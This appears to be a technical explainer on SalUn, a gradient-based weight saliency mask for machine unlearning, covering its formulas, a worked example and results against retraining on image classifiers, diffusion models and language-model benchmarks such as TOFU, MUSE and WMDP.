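# Gradient-based weight saliency masks for machine unlearning in classifiers, diffusion models and language models

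## What is machine unlearning, and how is its success measured?

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set. Research on it began largely in response to privacy law, particularly the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Deleting a person's records from a database does not remove their effect on a model already trained on them. Researchers have since applied the same techniques to copyrighted books, to image generators that produce nudity and to language models that can answer questions about weapons.

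Some unlearning methods change only part of the model. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) selects that part using a saliency mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which of the model's weights may change. Whether such a mask helps depends on what counts as successful unlearning, and researchers use different standards for different kinds of model.

The *forget set* is the training examples, or the class or concept, whose influence the developer wants to remove. The *retain set* is the data on which the model should keep performing as before, in the simplest case the rest of the training data. The *retrained model* is the model the developer would get by training from scratch without the forget set. It cannot have learned anything from the forget set, so it serves as the reference for other methods.

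Retraining would solve the problem exactly, but it takes about as much computation as training the original model did. This is manageable for a small image classifier. Fan and colleagues retrained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, in about 43 minutes. Most of the alternatives they tested took less than three minutes. For large language models, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, call retraining infeasible because training is expensive and it is hard to identify which documents carry the unwanted content. Developers therefore look for approximate methods that adjust the existing model.

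### Weights, losses and gradients

A neural network turns an input into an output using *weights*, adjustable numbers that set how strongly each intermediate value affects the next. A small image classifier has millions of them and a large language model has billions.

The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong a model's outputs are on a set of examples. It is high when a classifier gives the correct label a low probability, or when a language model gives a low probability to the words that come next in the text.

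The *gradient* of the loss is a list with one number per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. If the number is large, whether positive or negative, a small change to the weight has a strong effect on the loss. Ordinary training repeatedly computes the gradient and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

### The basic methods

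The simplest method is *fine-tuning*, in which the developer continues ordinary training on the retain set for a few more passes and relies on neural networks' tendency to forget what training no longer reinforces. *Gradient ascent* computes the usual gradient on the forget set but steps in the opposite direction, so that the loss on that set rises. This loss has no upper limit, and a long run can ruin the model completely.

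*Random labelling* trains the model in the ordinary way but with false targets. For a classifier, the developer gives each photograph in the forget set a randomly chosen wrong label. For an image generator, the developer pairs the name of the unwanted concept with images of something else.

Most methods add a second term to protect the rest of the model's abilities. As Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, the usual objective is then to find weights θ that minimize

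$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The retain loss is normally the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and the multiplier λ sets how much it counts. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent uses the negative of the ordinary loss on the forget set, while random labelling computes the ordinary loss on that set with wrong labels.

In work on language models, gradient ascent with a retain loss is called *gradient difference*. Two other forget losses are also common. *Negative preference optimization* treats each text in the forget set as a rejected answer and lowers its probability relative to the original model, which makes training more stable than plain ascent. *Preference optimization* trains the model to answer questions about the forget set with a reply such as "I don't know". Like random labelling, it replaces the old target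 with a new one.

### Examples, classes and concepts

A request to forget can cover scattered individual examples, a whole class or a concept, and the retrained model behaves very differently in each case. If a developer removes a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the retrained model still recognizes most of them, because it has learned from thousands of other photographs of cats, trucks and so on. If the developer instead removes every cat, the retrained model never learns to use the label "cat" and so misclassifies all of them.

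A concept such as nudity or virus engineering often has no definite set of training examples. To make the image generator Stable Diffusion forget nudity, Fan and colleagues generated 800 images with the model itself, using the prompt "a photo of a nude person", and used those as the forget set. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes two kinds of unlearning task for language models. Some tasks remove specific texts, which researchers usually first add to the model by fine-tuning. Others are open-ended and remove a body of knowledge from an off-the-shelf model, without access to the data that knowledge came from.

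### Measures for image classifiers

In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) assembled the measures that Fan and colleagues later adopted. Forget accuracy is the share of the forget set that the model still labels correctly. Papers usually report its complement, the error rate, and confusingly call it "unlearning accuracy". Retain accuracy is the share of the retain set that the model labels correctly, and test accuracy is measured on images that no model trained on. When the developer removes a class, the test set excludes that class.

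The fourth measure is membership inference, a test that uses the model's confidence to predict whether an example was in the training data. The score is the share of the forget set that the test classifies as *not* training data, so a higher score means the model shows less sign of having been trained on the forget set.

The average gap combines the four. For each measure one takes the absolute difference between the unlearned model and the retrained model, and then averages the differences. Fan and colleagues' figures for plain random labelling, with a random tenth of CIFAR-10 as the forget set, show how it works:

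| Measure | Retrained model | Random labelling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the forget set | 5.24% | 7.61% | 2.37 |
| Retain accuracy | 100.00% | 99.67% | 0.33 |
| Test accuracy | 94.26% | 92.83% | 1.43 |
| Membership inference | 12.88% | 37.36% | 24.48 |
| Average gap | | | 7.15 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from the membership inference score, which is too high because training on wrong labels left the model less sure of the forgotten photographs than a model that had never trained on them. The retrained model had none of these photographs in its training data, yet the test classified only about 13% of them correctly. The test is therefore a poor detector, and its score is useful only in comparison with the retrained model's.

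All four measures use only the model's outputs. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) compared the internal representations of unlearned models with those of a population of retrained models. It found that an unlearned model can pass output-based tests while its representations differ from those of retrained models in a structured way. A small average gap is therefore good evidence that an unlearned model behaves like a retrained one, but weaker evidence that the data have left no trace.

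### Measures for diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a class name or a text prompt. It assigns no labels, so researchers have to evaluate its images separately. Fan and colleagues prompted the unlearned model for the forgotten class and ran a separate image classifier on the results. The forgetting score is the share of images that the classifier does not place in that class. To test whether the model had forgotten nudity, they counted the images in which a detector found exposed body parts.

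Fan and colleagues measured utility, meaning how well the model still does everything else, with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images of the other classes with a reference set. A lower FID is better. The forgetting score has to be read alongside FID because a picture of pure static also counts as "not an airplane". Fan and colleagues suspected that a competing method's perfect forgetting score was partly due to poor images.

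Unlearning studies on diffusion models rarely include a reference model retrained without the forgotten data. Fan and colleagues trained one for a small diffusion model on CIFAR-10, and it scored 100% on forgetting and 11.69 on FID. They did not train one for Stable Diffusion because it would have taken too much compute.

### Measures for language models

Three benchmarks dominate the evaluation of language models, according to *K-Bench* (2026): TOFU, MUSE and WMDP.

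*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) contains 200 authors, invented so that no model could know them from elsewhere, with 20 questions and answers about each. A researcher fine-tunes a model on all 200 and then tries to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. The retrained model here is the same base model fine-tuned on only the remaining authors, which takes little enough compute to be practical.

TOFU computes *forget quality* from the truth ratio. For each question about a forgotten author, this is the average probability that the model gives to several wrong answers, divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with their distribution in the retrained model. Forget quality is the p-value of that test. A high value means that the test detects no significant difference between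 the two models, and a value below 0.05 counts as failure. *Model utility* is the harmonic mean of nine scores on the retained authors, real authors and general facts, so a single score near zero brings the mean close to zero.

Even with this design, forget quality can mislead when it is the only measure. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that a rival method passed comfortably, with a p-value of 0.58, because the model had degraded to producing incoherent text.

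*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text, with BBC news articles in one half and the Harry Potter novels in the other, and sets six criteria. Two test memory by checking whether the model can continue a passage word for word and whether it can answer questions about the content. Both scores measure the overlap between the model's text and the true text. A third, privacy leakage, compares the result of a membership inference test on the unlearned model with the result for the retrained model, and is best near zero. The remaining three cover utility on the retain set, larger forget sets and repeated requests.

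*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that WMDP involves no prior fine-tuning. It also has no retrained reference model. The aim is to lower accuracy on these questions while maintaining scores on general tests such as MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects.

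Dorna and colleagues tested how reliable such scores are by training 30 models with the TOFU forget set and 30 without it, then checking whether each score could separate the two groups. ROUGE, a common text-overlap score, reached 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so differences of a few points in ROUGE deserve caution.

### Matching retraining or forgetting as much as possible

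These measures reflect two ideas of success. Classifier studies mostly measure how close the unlearned model comes to the retrained one. Jia and colleagues stated in the sparsity paper that a higher error on the forget set "is not necessarily better", and *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) likewise scores methods by their distance from retraining. In most studies of diffusion and language models, by contrast, the less unwanted material the model can produce, the better, provided that it retains its utility.

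An unlearned model can achieve maximal forgetting and still be far from a retrained model. Suppose the forget set is 1,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 photographs. Based on Fan and colleagues' figure of 5.24%, a retrained model would mislabel about 52 of them. An unlearned model that mislabeled all 1,000 would score perfectly on maximal forgetting, but its error rate would be almost 95 percentage points above the retrained model's. Even if it matched the retrained model on the other three measures, its average gap would be about 24. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, plain fine-tuning had an average gap of 3.78, even though the model forgot almost none of the photographs in the forget set.

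The first standard makes sense when the purpose is privacy. If a classifier does well on everything except 1,000 particular photographs, its errors reveal which photographs somebody asked to have removed. Lee and colleagues call this over-unlearning and count it as a leak. The second standard is more reasonable for hazardous knowledge, because a developer who wants a model to be useless for building weapons doesn't care how much it could have learned from harmless textbooks.

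Language benchmarks differ in whether they measure success against a retrained model. TOFU's forget quality tests whether the unlearned model matches the retrained one. MUSE uses the retrained model as the reference for its privacy score, but treats lower as better for its two memory scores. On the news articles, the retrained model still scores 20.8 for verbatim memory and 33.1 for knowledge. Gradient ascent reduces both scores to zero, but it also reduces utility to zero.

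Papers can also use the same name for different standards. In *WAGLE*, Jia and colleagues report a "forget quality" on TOFU that compares the model's truth ratios on the forget set with those on the retain set, and they count a large difference as success. A retrained model would do well on this version, since Maini and colleagues found that its ratios on the two sets differ sharply, but so would a model whose ratios differ much more than a retrained model's.

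For these reasons, scores from different kinds of model cannot be compared. The outputs differ (a label, a picture, a passage of text), and so do the methods for judging them. The target also varies, even between datasets for the same kind of model. The image figures below come from Fan and colleagues, and the MUSE figure comes from Lee and colleagues.

| Model and data | Forget set | Measure | Retrained model | Maximal forgetting |
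|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, CIFAR-10 | random 10% | error on forget set | 5.24% | 100% |
| Classifier, CIFAR-100 | random 10% | error on forget set | 26.47% | 100% |
| Classifier, Tiny ImageNet | random 10% | error on forget set | 36.40% | 100% |
| Classifier, CIFAR-10 | one class | error on forget set | 100% | 100% |
| Small diffusion model, CIFAR-10 | one class | images judged outside the class | 100% | 100% |
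| Language model, MUSE News | news articles | knowledge score | 33.1 | 0 |
| Language model, WMDP | hazardous knowledge | accuracy, four options | none | about 25% (chance) |

A 30% error on the forget set would mean far too much forgetting on CIFAR-10 and slightly too little on Tiny ImageNet. The two standards agree only when the developer removes a whole class. Across architectures, it is safer to compare the same method on the same model with and without a mask.

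## How is a gradient saliency mask computed and used?

SalUn's mask is a separate component, so a researcher can compare an unlearning method with and without it. The developer computes one gradient on the forget set and uses it to choose which weights may change. The developer then runs random labelling with a retain loss, discarding updates to all other weights.

### Choosing the weights

Fan and colleagues start from the loss that gradient ascent would raise. For a classifier, this is the ordinary training loss on the forget set with its correct labels. For a diffusion model, it is the error the network makes when it predicts the noise in a noisy version of a forget-set image. The developer computes the gradient of this loss, ℓ_f, at the original weights θ_o and compares the absolute value for each weight with a threshold γ:

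$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \left|\dfrac{\partial \ell_f}{\partial \theta_i}(\theta_o)\right| \ge \gamma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

By default, the threshold γ is the median, so half the weights are updated. The SalUn paper calls this the median of the gradient vector, but it must mean the median of the absolute values. Positive and negative gradients largely balance, so their plain median is near zero and nearly every weight would pass. Dine, Furon and Faure (2025) used the median absolute value when they tested SalUn in *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients*. A single threshold covers the whole network, so layers with larger gradients contribute more of the selected weights.

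The developer averages the gradient over the forget set before taking absolute values. A weight's positive gradient from one photograph can therefore cancel its negative gradient from another, so a weight that matters to both can fall below the threshold. Dine and colleagues object that the mask ignores how much the gradient varies between examples and that the threshold is arbitrary.

The cancellation makes little difference to which weights are selected in at least one setting. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, built a second mask from averaged squared gradients, which cannot cancel. They made a ResNet-18 forget one class at a time, with each mask selecting half the weights. The overlap they report implies that the two masks shared about 91% of their selected weights on CIFAR-10 and 97%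 on CIFAR-100.

A classifier's gradient on a photograph shrinks towards zero as the model's probability for the correct label approaches one. In a model that fits its training data closely, the mask therefore depends mostly on the forget-set photographs whose correct labels get the lowest probabilities. A median threshold still selects half the weights, however small the gradients are.

### Changing only the selected weights

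For a classifier, SalUn minimizes

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f,\; y'\neq y}\big[\ell_{CE}(\theta; x, y')\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_{CE}(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

Here D_f is the forget set, D_r is the retain set, ℓ_CE is the cross-entropy loss (the usual classification loss) and y′ is a random wrong label for the photograph x. The first term is random labelling, the second is the retain loss, and α sets the balance between them.

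A diffusion model has no labels to randomize, so Fan and colleagues mismatch prompts instead:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\in D_f,\; t,\,\epsilon,\; c'\neq c}\big[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t|c') - \epsilon_\theta(x_t|c)\rVert_2^2\big] + \beta\, \ell_{MSE}(\theta; D_r)$$

In this formula, x_t is the image x after t steps of added noise ε, and ε_θ(x_t|c) is the noise that the network predicts when its prompt is c. The first term trains the network to make its prediction for the forgotten concept c match its prediction for another concept c′. To remove nudity from Stable Diffusion, for example, Fan and colleagues paired "a photo of a nude person" with "a photo of a person wearing clothes". The second term is the ordinary training loss ℓ_MSE on the retain set. As written, both predictions in the first term come from the model being trained, so training could also move the prediction for c′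 toward the prediction for c. The retain loss discourages this change to c′.

In both cases each training step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(m \odot \nabla L(\theta)\big)$$

where η is the learning rate and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Wherever the mask is zero, the weight keeps its original value. The final model is therefore θ_o + m ⊙ Δθ, where Δθ is the total change.

The mask applies to both the random labelling and the retain loss. Training can therefore repair damage to the model's other abilities only by changing the same selected weights used for forgetting.

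Fan and colleagues ran SalUn on the classifier for 10 passes through the data, compared with 182 for the retrained model. On the small diffusion model they used 1,000 training steps, compared with 80,000.

Replacing the loss L allows the same mask to be used with other unlearning methods. Fan and colleagues combined it with fine-tuning and gradient ascent, among others, and *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) combined it with AMUN. That paper also argues that training on the retain set, when it is available, is enough to preserve utility. If so, the mask should matter most when a developer no longer has the retain set.

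### A worked example

Suppose a network has six weights, with forget gradients of 0.02, −0.30, 0.11, −0.05, 0.41 and 0.08. Their absolute values, in order, are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.30 and 0.41. The median is 0.095, so the mask selects the second, third and fifth weights.

The table shows one update with a learning rate of 0.1. The original weights and the gradients of the unlearning objective L are invented for illustration.

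| Weight | Forget gradient | Mask | Original value | Gradient of L | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.40 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.81 |
| 4 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 1 | −0.60 | −0.50 | −0.55 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.30 |

The second weight, for instance, moves by −0.1 × 0.40 = −0.04. The first and fourth weights have larger gradients under L than the third, so random labelling without a mask would move them further than the third. The mask keeps them fixed because their forget gradients were small.

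### Two losses and one fixed mask

SalUn selects weights with one loss and changes them with another. The mask measures how sensitive the loss on the correct labels is to each weight, while the update trains the model on wrong labels and on retained data. Fan and colleagues note that the forget loss of any existing method could be used to compute the mask. They chose the one from gradient ascent because it was simple and worked well.

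Habbati and colleagues measured how much the choice of labels affects the mask by computing masks for the same forget-set images with correct and with random labels. Their figures imply a moderate mismatch: the two masks shared about 81% of their selected weights on CIFAR-10 and 84% on CIFAR-100, where two random masks would share 50%. They caution that the overlap doesn't reflect the labels alone, because both masks use the same images and so inherit the same patterns of activity in the network.

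The mask also stays fixed, although the gradients change as soon as the weights do. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) found that the set of salient neurons in text-to-image diffusion models changed after every step, and concluded that a fixed selection goes out of date early in training. Their method, TRuST, selects neurons again as training proceeds.

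When Mansi and colleagues recomputed the mask with SalUn's noise-prediction loss, unlearning still took more than five times as many steps as with TRuST, which selects neurons by how well the generated image matches the prompt. *Sculpting Memory* (2025) describes a compromise for removing several concepts from a diffusion model. The method replaces part of the mask every few steps and keeps the update fraction constant.

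A fixed mask adds little computation. With a random tenth of CIFAR-10 as the forget set, one pass over that set is about 1% of the work of ten passes over all the data. Fan and colleagues measured 2.66 minutes with the mask and 2.64 without. Dine and colleagues instead report that SalUn was about 55% slower than unmasked random labelling, because it needs a third gradient in addition to those for the forget and retain terms. Computing the third gradient at every step would explain a slowdown of that size, but SalUn's published algorithm does not require this.

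### Soft thresholding

Fan and colleagues also tried a version without a mask. It adds a penalty on the distance from the original weights:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta) + \mu \lVert \theta - \theta_o \rVert_1$$

The last term is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute changes in all the weights, and μ sets its strength. Such penalties tend to leave many weights exactly unchanged.

Each iteration has two parts. An ordinary gradient step moves every weight, giving θ′. A *proximal step* then pulls each weight back towards its original value by ημ, and any weight closer than that returns to its original value exactly:

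$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_{o,i} + \operatorname{sign}(\theta'_i - \theta_{o,i})\,\max\big(|\theta'_i - \theta_{o,i}| - \eta\mu,\; 0\big)$$

In the six-weight example, let μ be 0.2, so that ημ is 0.02. The gradient step alone would change the weights by −0.025, −0.040, 0.010, −0.030, 0.050 and 0.002. After the proximal step, the changes are −0.005, −0.020, 0, −0.010, 0.030 and 0. The first, second, fourth and fifth weights therefore move, whereas the hard mask moved the second, third and fifth. A weight at its original value now moves only if the magnitude of its gradient under L is larger than μ.

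Soft thresholding avoids both the mismatch between losses and the fixed selection, because it applies its test to the current gradient of L at every step. But with a random tenth of CIFAR-10 as the forget set, its average gap from the retrained model was 2.19, compared with 1.15 for the hard mask. It worked best when Fan and colleagues reduced μ steadily during training, which leaves the weights almost unrestricted by the end. They suspect the hard mask did better because it strictly limits how many weights change, and they kept it as the default. The comparison cannot confirm this explanation, because the soft version also selects different weights and shrinks the changes it allows.

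*WSS-CL* (2025) softens the selection in another way. It uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, to turn each weight's gradient into a graded saliency value and scales the update accordingly. Fan and colleagues' conference slides list finer-grained masks as an open problem.

### How many weights should change?

Fan and colleagues varied the fraction of weights updated in image classification and image generation. They report "sparsity", the share of weights that are frozen, so each percentage here is 100% minus theirs.

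The model forgets too little if too few weights can change, and too much if too many can. In the classifier, a small update fraction left both the error on the forget set and the membership inference score below those of the retrained model. When Fan and colleagues made the small diffusion model forget airplanes, it still generated them with an update fraction of 10%, while at 90% it forgot them but its images of other classes got worse.

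Fan and colleagues found that updating 50% of the weights was a reasonable default but not always the best choice. When they searched in steps of ten percentage points on CIFAR-10, the best fraction of weights to update fell as the forget set grew. Their explanation is that a larger forget set affects the model more, so updates must be restricted more tightly to contain the damage. This is consistent with the fact that a larger forget set means more of the training examples carry wrong labels.

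Fan and colleagues tuned the update fraction, from 10% to 90%, and the learning rate together for the main classifier results, so those scores do not simply reflect the 50% default. They kept the fraction at 50% in the diffusion experiments. A developer running such a search would naturally try to match the retrained model, but usually does not have one outside the laboratory.

The default can also fail on image generators that produce an image in a single pass instead of removing noise over many steps. *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) applied SalUn to such models. Updating 50% of the weights made image quality collapse, so its experiments updated only the top 5%.

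### Where the idea came from

Gradient saliency masks are named after *input saliency maps*, which are used to explain a classifier's decisions. An input saliency map uses the gradient of the model's output with respect to each pixel to show which parts of a picture affected the result most. Fan and colleagues asked whether a similar map over the weights could guide unlearning.

Another source is *weight pruning*, which sets unimportant weights to zero to make a network smaller. In a 2023 paper on sparsity, Jia and colleagues, two of whom later co-wrote SalUn, proposed to "prune first, then unlearn". They set the 95% of ResNet-18's weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, then ran standard unlearning methods on the rest.

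Fine-tuning to remove one CIFAR-10 class produced a forget-set error of 22.5% in the full network and 73.6% in the pruned one, which is closer to the retrained model's 100%. Pruning reduced the average gap from 25.78 to 11.50, and also reduced it for gradient ascent and the other methods tested. But it lowered the retrained model's test accuracy from 94.8% to 91.8%.

Jia and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason. For gradient ascent on a single training example, they bounded the distance e(m) between the weights of the unlearned and the retrained model:

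$$e(m) = O\big(\eta^2\, t\, \lVert m \odot (\theta_t - \theta_{\text{init}})\rVert_2\, \sigma(m)\big)$$

Here m marks the weights that survive pruning, t is the number of training steps, θ_t − θ_init is how far training moved the weights from their starting values, and σ(m) measures how sharply the loss curves along the surviving weights. When fewer weights survive, the total distance they moved during training is smaller, and so is the bound.

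They then combined pruning and unlearning by adding the penalty γ‖θ‖₁ to fine-tuning, which pushes the weights towards zero. SalUn's soft version instead penalizes ‖θ − θ_o‖₁, which makes the changes to the weights sparse without pruning the network. Fan and colleagues chose this because a good pruning pattern can be hard to find for a model such as a diffusion model, and because users may not want a pruned model that performs worse.

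SalUn borrows the idea from pruning, but the theoretical argument does not carry over. Pruning sets a weight to zero, which leaves no trace of the forget set in it, whereas SalUn freezes a weight at the value it reached when the forget set was still in the training data. At the default update fraction, SalUn freezes half the network's weights and relies on changes to the other half to cancel whatever influence remains.

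### The assumption behind the mask

SalUn therefore needs a different justification. Fan and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks are somewhat modular, meaning that one can update parts of them separately. They also cite attempts to find the weights that hold a particular fact in a language model in order to edit that fact. SalUn rests on the hypothesis that the forget set's influence is concentrated in some of the weights and that large forget gradients identify them.

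The gradient measures how the loss would respond to a small change in a weight now, not how much the forget set shaped that weight during training. A weight that is important for recognizing images in general could have a large gradient on almost any set of photographs.

*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that the justification for existing saliency masks has been mainly empirical, and offers a reason for selecting weights individually. Let g_f and g_r be a weight's gradients under the forgetting and retention objectives, and let g_u = g_f + g_r. If g_u is close to zero but g_f or g_r is not, then g_f and g_r must have opposite signs. Any small change to that weight then improves one objective and worsens the other, so it makes sense to leave the weight unchanged.

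This argument supports a threshold on the combined gradient, but SalUn's mask uses only the forget gradient. If a weight has g_f = 0.30 and g_r = −0.28, the combined gradient is only 0.02, so by this argument the weight should be frozen. SalUn would select it because 0.30 exceeds the threshold of 0.095 from the worked example.

A mask could also help because freezing half the weights limits how far unlearning can move the model, whichever half is frozen. If this limit accounts for the benefit, a random mask that updates the same fraction of weights should work as well as a saliency mask. The random mask should do worse if the forget set's influence is concentrated in the weights with large gradients.

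## How close does masked unlearning come to retraining an image classifier?

Fan and colleagues tested SalUn mainly with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using a random 10% or 50% of the training photographs as the forget set. They ran each method ten times and compared it with a retrained model. SalUn had the smallest average gap from the retrained model in both cases, 1.15 when forgetting 10% and 2.65 when forgetting 50%. Random labelling without the mask had gaps of 7.15 and 6.65.

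This section introduces several competing methods. *Influence unlearning* estimates how the weights would differ if the model had been trained without the forget set, and applies that change directly. *Boundary shrink* and *boundary expanding* move the classifier's boundaries between classes around the forgotten photographs. *L1-sparse unlearning* is Jia and colleagues' method of fine-tuning with a sparsity penalty.

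The table gives each method's average gap and, beside it, the mean gap over the three accuracy measures alone, leaving out membership inference.

| Method | 10%: average gap | 10%: accuracy only | 50%: average gap | 50%: accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 3.78 | 1.64 | 6.79 | 3.34 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.12 | 1.77 | 7.15 | 3.51 |
| Influence unlearning | 4.06 | 2.01 | 5.36 | 3.15 |
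| Boundary expanding | 2.76 | 1.88 | 3.72 | 3.10 |
| Boundary shrink | 2.67 | 2.25 | 8.13 | 6.56 |
| L1-sparse | 2.26 | 2.00 | 5.72 | 2.79 |
| Random labelling | 7.15 | 1.38 | 6.65 | 1.32 |
| SalUn | 1.15 | 1.03 | 2.65 | 2.77 |
| SalUn, soft version | 2.19 | 0.72 | 4.30 | 1.66 |

### Where the improvement comes from

With a forget set of 10%, SalUn's mask lowered random labelling's membership inference score from 37.4% to 14.4%, close to the retrained model's 12.9%. This cut the gap to the retrained model on that score from 24.48 to 1.51 percentage points, which accounts for about 96% of SalUn's total improvement over random labelling.

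The mean gap on the other three measures fell only from 1.38 to 1.03, mostly because test accuracy improved by about one point. The error on the forget set came no closer to the retrained model's 5.24%. It was 2.37 points too high with random labelling and 2.39 points too low with SalUn.

When half the data had to be forgotten, the mask made the accuracy measures worse. SalUn's mean gap on them was 2.77, about twice that of unmasked random labelling. Its accuracy on the retained images fell to 94.28%, compared with 100% for the retrained model. SalUn still had the better average gap overall because its membership inference result was about 20 points better.

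In the abstract of the SalUn paper, Fan and colleagues report "a 0.2% gap compared to exact unlearning on the CIFAR-10 dataset". They do not say there which measure they mean, but the only match in their main results is the error on the forget set when 50% of the training data is forgotten. That error was 7.75% for SalUn and 7.91% for the retrained model, a gap of 0.16 points on one measure. In the same run, SalUn lost 5.72 points of accuracy on the retained data.

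The evidence for the mask on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on one membership inference test, which is poor at detecting whether a model was trained on a given image. *AMUN* (2025) used both the usual test and a stronger attack called RMIA in its evaluation.

SalUn had the smallest average gap of any method at forget-set sizes of 20% (1.11) and 30% (1.76), but at 40% boundary expanding had a slightly smaller gap than SalUn, 2.62 against 2.78.

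### Adding the mask to other methods

Fan and colleagues also put the mask on three other methods. The average gap fell every time, but by very different amounts.

| Method | 10%: no mask | 10%: mask | 50%: no mask | 50%: mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelling | 7.15 | 1.15 | 6.65 | 2.65 |
| Fine-tuning | 3.78 | 2.37 | 6.79 | 3.99 |
| Influence unlearning | 4.06 | 3.57 | 5.36 | 4.94 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.12 | 4.06 | 7.15 | 5.16 |

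The 6.65 for unmasked random labelling comes from the paper's main results. The appendix gives 4.95 for the same experiment, but this is almost certainly a copying error, because all four scores it lists for that experiment are identical to those for the 10% forget set. If 4.95 were right, the mask's benefit on the 50% forget set would be 2.3 points instead of 4.

For gradient ascent at 10%, the mask raised the error on the forget set only from 0.69% to 0.84%, so the model had forgotten almost none of the photographs with or without it.

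The fine-tuning result looks better, but with the mask, retain accuracy fell from 99.88% to 96.06% and test accuracy from 94.06% to 89.89%. This is surprising because a mask only restricts which weights can change, so masked fine-tuning should disturb the model less. The drops suggest that the masked run used a higher learning rate.

A method can match the retrained model's forget-set error without specifically forgetting those images. Masked fine-tuning misclassified 5.33% of the forget set, close to the retrained model's 5.24%, but it also misclassified 3.94% of the retain set, where the retrained model made no errors. Most of its errors on the forget set therefore came from general damage to the model. *Designing to Forget* (2026) also objects to the metric, because two models can have similar accuracy and still disagree about individual images. It proposes measuring the difference between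 their predictions directly.

### Forgetting a class, and forgetting repeatedly

When the forget set was one whole CIFAR-10 class, SalUn and L1-sparse unlearning both had an average gap of 0.56 from retraining. Unmasked random labelling had a gap of 3.20, almost entirely because the model still recognized about a tenth of the forgotten class. With the mask, it recognized 0.09%.

SalUn did better than its tie with L1-sparse unlearning suggests. Almost all of its gap comes from test accuracy, which was higher than the retrained model's (94.56% against 92.47%), and the average gap counts any difference from the retrained model as a fault, even an improvement. L1-sparse unlearning instead lost about two points of retain accuracy.

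Class forgetting also raises the most doubt about whether hidden traces of the forgotten data remain. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) repeated the one-class experiment and again found that SalUn reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero. But a *linear probe*, a new linear classifier trained on the network's internal features, recognized the forgotten class 92.6% of the time. After SalUn was used to forget 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, the probe still reached 56.5%. These results show that SalUn mainly changed how the network maps its features to labels. They do not measure how much memory is left, because a probe can often separate classes that a network never trained on. Habbati and colleagues also examined features after class forgetting on CIFAR-10 and found that a random mask gave results equivalent to the saliency mask's.

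Repeated removal requests were less of a problem. Fan and colleagues used SalUn to remove 10% of CIFAR-10 five times in a row, and its average gap from retraining stayed between 1.44 and 1.75. After the fifth round, when half the data had been removed, the gap was smaller than the 2.65 from removing half at once, and accuracy on the retained data was 100% rather than 94.28%. If each round ran for the usual ten passes, the model may have had more training to recover.

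The only baseline in this experiment was fine-tuning, and it seems to have been poorly tuned. Its gap was 6.70 in the first round but 3.78 in the main 10% experiment, even though the two tasks are the same.

### Other datasets and networks

The SalUn paper's appendix covers two more networks and three more datasets. VGG-16 is an older convolutional network, and Swin-T is a small *vision transformer*, which splits an image into patches and uses attention to relate them. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, each with a tenth as many examples. The figures are average gaps.

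| Change from the main experiment | Random labelling, 10% | SalUn, 10% | Random labelling, 50% | SalUn, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1.75 | 1.29 | 2.91 | 2.54 |
| Swin-T | 4.99 | 4.07 | 12.00 | 7.21 |
| SVHN | 3.23 | 0.53 | 1.26 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.20 | 7.54 | 15.90 | 5.00 |

SalUn beat unmasked random labelling in every row, by six points on ResNet-18 but by less than half a point on VGG-16. On SVHN, its advantage was 2.7 points at 10% and 0.07 at 20%. The SVHN results need some caution because the table has identical scores for influence unlearning and L1-sparse unlearning at 10%.

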